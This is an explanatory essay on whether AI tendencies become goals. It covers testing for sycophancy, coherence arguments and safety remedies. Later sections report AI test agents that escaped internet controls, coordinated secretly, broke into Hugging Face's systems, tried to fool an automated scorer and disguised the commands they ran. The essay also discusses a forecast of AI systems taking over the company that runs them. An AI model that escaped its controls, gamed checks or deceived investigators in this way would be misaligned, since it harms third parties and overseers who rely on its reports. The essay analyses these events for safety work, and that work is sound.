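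The same behaviour can also fit several combinations of beliefs and goals. Someone who knows that a dog wants food can infer from its movements where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with AI systems, both the beliefs and the goals are often unknown. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, even complete records of the system's choices and their results leave its expectations uncertain. For patients on the blood pressure drug, it could expect treatment B to succeed anywhere from 40 percentage points less often than A to 80 points more often. Testing the system on these patients would show which treatment it chooses, but the same uncertainty would return in the next unfamiliar situation. Bellot and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair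 or harmful.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models sometimes behave differently when monitored. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs.

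There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test, though a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on it. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a secondary source, reports that misaligned behaviour increased, but not by much, when Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in a Mythos model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, test both whether models sabotage safety research and whether they can tell an evaluation from real use.

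### A worked protocol for one drift

Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false claim in 20% of conversations when the claim comes in the first message, and in 35% when it comes in the twentieth. A tester would need 138 new conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the 5% significance level.

The chatbot might be copying its own earlier agreeable replies, which would be a feedback loop, or it might be seeking the user's approval. To find out, the tester collects 700 different conversations, stops each just before the false claim, and gives it to six identical copies of the model with one change each. Schulz and Scheuber recommend identical copies because any consistent difference in how they respond must come from the change.

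| Test | What the tester changes | Endorsement if it is a loop | Endorsement if it seeks approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Adds neutral text of similar length | About 35% | About 35% |
| Move the target | Rewrites the user's reactions to welcome corrections and dislike agreement | About 35% | Falls |
| Cut the link | Sends the answer to a file the user will never see | About 35% | Falls |
| Make approval worthless | Shows the model that nobody uses this user's ratings | About 35% | Falls if approval is only a means to good ratings |
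| Raise the cost | Requires three extra searches before agreeing, none before correcting | About 35% | Falls if the searches cost more than approval is worth |
| Clean the history | Replaces the model's agreeable replies with neutral ones but keeps the user's tone | Falls towards 20% | About 35% |

A sample of 262 conversations per test would give a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 20% at a 1% significance level, which adjusts for five comparisons. But the loop explanation predicts no change in four of the tests, and 262 conversations are too few to check that closely, because a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a fall of 8 percentage points. With 700, the 95% interval narrows to about 5 points either way. The conversations have to be distinct, because 700 continuations of one conversation would be little evidence about any other.

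The tester should also ask separate copies of the model whether this user welcomes corrections and whether anyone will read the answer. Like counting visits to the food tray, these questions check whether the change has been detected. If it hasn't, an unchanged result doesn't show whether the behaviour is a habit. Other models should forecast each result, and the people who score the answers shouldn't know which test produced them.

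Some copies will probably mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. The tester should report these runs separately but also keep them in the main analysis. One intervention may arouse more suspicion than another, and removing these runs would then make the groups less comparable.

If endorsement falls only in the last test, the loop is the better explanation. If it falls when the target moves and when the link is cut, but not when the history is clean, approval-seeking is better supported. The result may well be mixed. For example, if moving the target and cleaning the history each lowered endorsement to 28%, both mechanisms would probably be contributing. The tester could then make both changes together to see whether endorsement returned to 20%.

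## Whether a robust tendency amounts to a goal, and why it matters for safety

Nate Soares argues that a sufficiently robust tendency is already a kind of goal. Long tasks, such as large engineering projects, run into unforeseen problems. A system that reliably completes such tasks has to notice each problem, find a way past it and turn back towards the same result. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings or internal mechanisms. For example, it would start to make sense to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it emptied out the oranges someone had put in, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in.

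On Soares's view, skill at long tasks and goal-directedness are nearly the same property, and both come in degrees. He agrees with Turner that a system may not want what its training rewarded. A capable system that wants the wrong thing would treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

### Obstacles, and drift that meets none

A system that faces a wide range of new obstacles can't store a response to every combination of them. It needs a more compact method, and keeping track of the outcome is an obvious candidate.

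A simple rule can sometimes achieve the same result. A program that always follows the wall on its right will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, including mazes that are new to it, without representing the exit. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* calls this "implicit goal-directedness", in which a rule that maps situations directly to actions brings the world to a particular state. But a locked door would stop the wall-follower, while a planner would look for a key. Soares's argument is therefore strongest when the obstacles are of different kinds.

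It barely addresses drift that meets no obstacles. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users meets little resistance, because most users don't object. This tendency could spread to millions of conversations without the chatbot having to revise a plan.

Selection can also get a group past obstacles that would stop its members. Suppose each of 1,000 programs follows a fixed route, and each new obstacle blocks nine routes in ten. A single program has a one in ten billion chance of getting past ten obstacles. But if someone copies the survivors back up to 1,000 after each obstacle, with random changes to their routes, about 100 will get past the next one. The group will almost certainly pass all ten, although no program ever revises its own route.

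By Soares's behavioural standard, the group might count as wanting the outcome, but a tester could still distinguish it from a planner. If an obstacle blocks every existing route, the process ends, whereas a planner might work out a new route before trying it. Selection also needs many attempts, which is impractical for a task like building a bridge. If a single system succeeds at such a task on its first attempt, the distinction between a robust tendency and a goal largely disappears.

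### Does coherence imply goals?

An older argument is that rationality alone leads to goals. If a system's preferences are inconsistent, someone can exploit it with a money pump, so a highly capable system should end up maximising the expected value of some utility function. Many people took this to mean that such a system would pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones.

Shah objects that every system already maximises some utility function. For any system, define

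U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Even a robot that only twitches on the floor perfectly maximises a function that gives the highest value to twitching. Since the description fits all behaviour, it can't by itself imply that a system is dangerous. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but that the argument for expecting this has to rest on how people build AI.

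Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a theory can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits whatever a system does, but the system may have real preferences that conflict with one another. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than at the start and can use the gym only in the evenings.

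If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership but weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to become more consistent. Its makers also have a reason to make it more consistent, and more consistent competitors may replace it. Grace expects such changes to leave a system with roughly the same preferences but less wasted effort, which would make it more goal-directed.

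This pressure may be weak, since people still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists conditions for a system to reform itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to matter to it, and it must treat them as a reason to change.

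Richard Ngo, replying to Grace, doubts that anybody knows what a preference inside a real system is. He compares utility to the health points of a video game character. One could prove theorems about health points, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress.

Another critic points out that a system can avoid money pumps without a utility function. Suppose the system can't rank a jewelled egg against a wedding album. It might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the same egg with a scratch, and end up worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The egg and the album remain unranked, so no utility function describes the system's preferences, yet nobody can exploit it in this way.

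Shah and Grace turned out to agree on a good deal. Grace explains how weak goals might become stronger, while Shah objects to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Grace accepts that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences "beyond a tendency to behave certain ways". The walker that goes right on 80% of trials loses nothing it values by doing so, and so has no inconsistency to repair. Its makers might want to change it, but they would be as likely to remove the tendency as to turn it into a goal.

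### How a tendency could become a goal

Training can supply the step that the coherence arguments leave out. One commenter on Shah's essay argued that training that scores systems on later outcomes weeds out those that go round in circles. Another replied that this is a good argument about training, not about coherence.

*EVOKE* (2026) describes an experiment in which training made a language-model agent rely less on habit. The researchers built 812 pairs of decisions from games the agent had not seen. The two decisions in each pair had the same situation, history and available actions but different goals, so no single action was right for both. Before the main training, the agent got both right in only 19.5% of pairs. More than half of its errors were habitual, meaning it chose the action suited to the other goal. Training it on the same situations with different goals more than doubled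 its success. With further training to rank good actions above bad ones, habitual errors fell to 6.4% of decisions.

This experiment shows why developers may train habits out of their systems. A habit is enough when each situation calls for one response, but people want an assistant that can do different things in the same situation. The experiment doesn't show that an agent will acquire a goal of its own, because the researchers supplied the goals.

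The change can be sudden. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies simulated agents that learn to find food and water while avoiding predators. Early in training, they mostly stayed near their starting point. After about 20,000 rounds of training, they began to travel farther, return to useful places, make more tools and balance their need for food against their need for water. The usual reward graph showed only part of this shift, so developers who watched only that graph could miss it. The new behaviour was more structured and better suited to the task, but this doesn't prove that the agents represented an objective.

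An early tendency may also affect which goal a system later acquires. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Conspicuous features of the environment strongly influenced what the agents pursued, and goals learned early could persist and shape later ones. An attraction to keys, like the one in the grid-world experiments, might therefore become part of a more general aim if later training rewarded planning.

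Hägele and colleagues give reasons to expect this to be difficult. They argue that very few of the ways a system could behave over time would optimise a fixed objective, so developers should not expect such behaviour without considerable effort. They trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, their average error shrank faster than the scatter in their results. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

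But developers are already making that effort, because customers want systems that can finish long tasks. If Soares is right, such systems would probably be somewhat goal-directed.

### Different problems, different remedies

A tendency without a goal gives a system no reason of its own to hide the tendency or resist correction. If a chatbot flatters people only because raters slightly preferred agreeable answers, it won't flatter less during a test to avoid retraining. Developers can change the training data or the reward and measure whether the flattery declines. But a system that wants approval, or anything else that retraining would take away, could have a reason to behave well only during tests.

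Correcting a tendency can still be hard when many systems share it. Suppose ten companies start with equal numbers of users, and each company's chatbot endorses false claims in 35% of the relevant conversations. One company lowers its rate to 20%, but some of its users liked being agreed with.

| Change | Average across all users |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| One company corrects its chatbot and keeps its users | 33.5% |
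| One company corrects its chatbot but loses 5% of its users to the others each month, for a year | 34.2% |
| All ten companies correct their chatbots | 20% |

Each chatbot is easy to correct and does not resist correction, but companies are reluctant to correct their own because they fear users will choose another. Shutting down one uncorrected chatbot would achieve little, because its users would move to similar ones. An effective remedy would have to change what the companies compete on, for example by publishing each company's rate of false agreement or setting a limit on that rate for all of them.

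A goal-directed system may contain something specific that developers can find and stop, but the system might anticipate the attempt. Developers therefore need protections that don't rely on its cooperation, such as isolation from the internet and monitors it can't alter.

Removing the incentive for a behaviour is also different from forbidding it. Krueger and colleagues would rather have a recommender with no incentive to change its users' interests than one with an incentive to preserve them. A recommender with an incentive to preserve interests might keep people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

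### The case for worrying most about goals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around the controls that were meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider the incident the first real-world case of a loss of control over AI, although its immediate consequences were limited.

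OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *the hugging face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the agents already had a way to work out the answers to their test. They had read that the automated scorer might also check how they had got the answers, and most of the attackers were looking for information that would help them fool it. Cotra, who helped to investigate the incident independently, had expected to find that they were stealing the answers.

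Once the agents had the answers, they changed their plans when they came to believe that the answers alone would not earn a pass. A fixed habit of looking up answers would have ended at that point. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method, so the agents were wrong and their extra work gained them nothing. Their behaviour still fits the definition of goal-directedness used here, because it depended on the outcome they expected.

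It also probably began as a tendency. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs that produced the main model, attempts to cheat by searching for hidden files or probing the system became more common, and that training then reinforced them. The test gave this tendency plenty of opportunity, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

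*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether a smarter version of the agents would have tried to cover its tracks. Some had already experimented with doing so. In about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra's team examined, an agent ran one command while making it look as though it had run another. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but the same technique could mislead a human investigator.

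Cotra regards the incident as a major step towards AI systems taking over the company that runs them. In August 2026, Cotra expected that within about six months, leading systems would be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could interfere with monitoring, recruit newer models and eventually control how the company develops later ones. This forecast depends on future agents having lasting control as a goal, whereas the goal of the agents in July was mostly to pass a test. One reader suggested that they were just trying very hard to complete their task. That explanation makes their motives less alarming, but it fits Soares's warning that a system trained to overcome obstacles may treat human restrictions as obstacles.

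Some features of the incident look more like a diffuse process. Agents took up goals from one another, and some worked on projects that didn't help with their own tasks. One paused over an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran low. Projects could therefore outlast the agents that started them.

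The remedies overlap too. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT, attempts to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and strengthening isolation and monitoring in case the training fails.

### The case for worrying most about diffuse processes

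People who worry about robust agent-agnostic processes or gradual disempowerment think humans could lose influence through many ordinary decisions that each look acceptable on their own. They would still worry if every agent in such a test behaved perfectly.

In news recommendation, for example, a site that publishes inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers and seem to predict clicks better as a result, like the news site that lost its readers with broad tastes. The stories can also change the readers who stay. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false story once makes people more likely to believe it later, which could make them more interested in similar stories.

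Population-based training increased this kind of drift in the simulation, though an engineer might regard it as a routine improvement because it leaves the measure of success unchanged. The extra drift came from how the procedure chose among many recommenders, so inspecting one recommender for a plan to manipulate people could miss the problem. Replacing that recommender would not help for long if the same procedure chose the next one.

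The evidence of serious harm is weaker here than in the Hugging Face case, because it comes largely from a crude simulation. Many people have adopted the same AI bias in real cases, such as the growing attention to appendices in peer review, but these cases are much less dangerous than a break-in. Slow processes are also harder to study, because many other things have changed by the time a trend is clear.

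Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, predicted in January 2026 that the failures of advanced AI would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The Hugging Face incident counts against a strong version of that prediction, because hundreds of agents worked towards related ends for days. It also fits their warnings that badly specified rewards could produce consistent errors, and that correcting errors along the way makes long efforts more coherent. The message board may have helped agents make such corrections, because they could build on whatever had worked for others.

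### Harm that nobody intended

No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by a security think tank, describes several other recent incidents in which AI models acted against real systems without specific authorisation. The lack of an instruction doesn't settle who was responsible, because people can often foresee harm they don't intend.

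OpenAI acknowledges that it had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI also concluded that if its current monitoring system had been running on the test, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

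The same standard can also apply when no system has a goal. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues published simple tests for whether a learning method shifts its own users, so a company that trains recommenders can check its method in advance. If the method fails and the company knowingly uses it anyway, the company can't excuse the result by showing that neither its staff nor its software meant to change anyone's interests.
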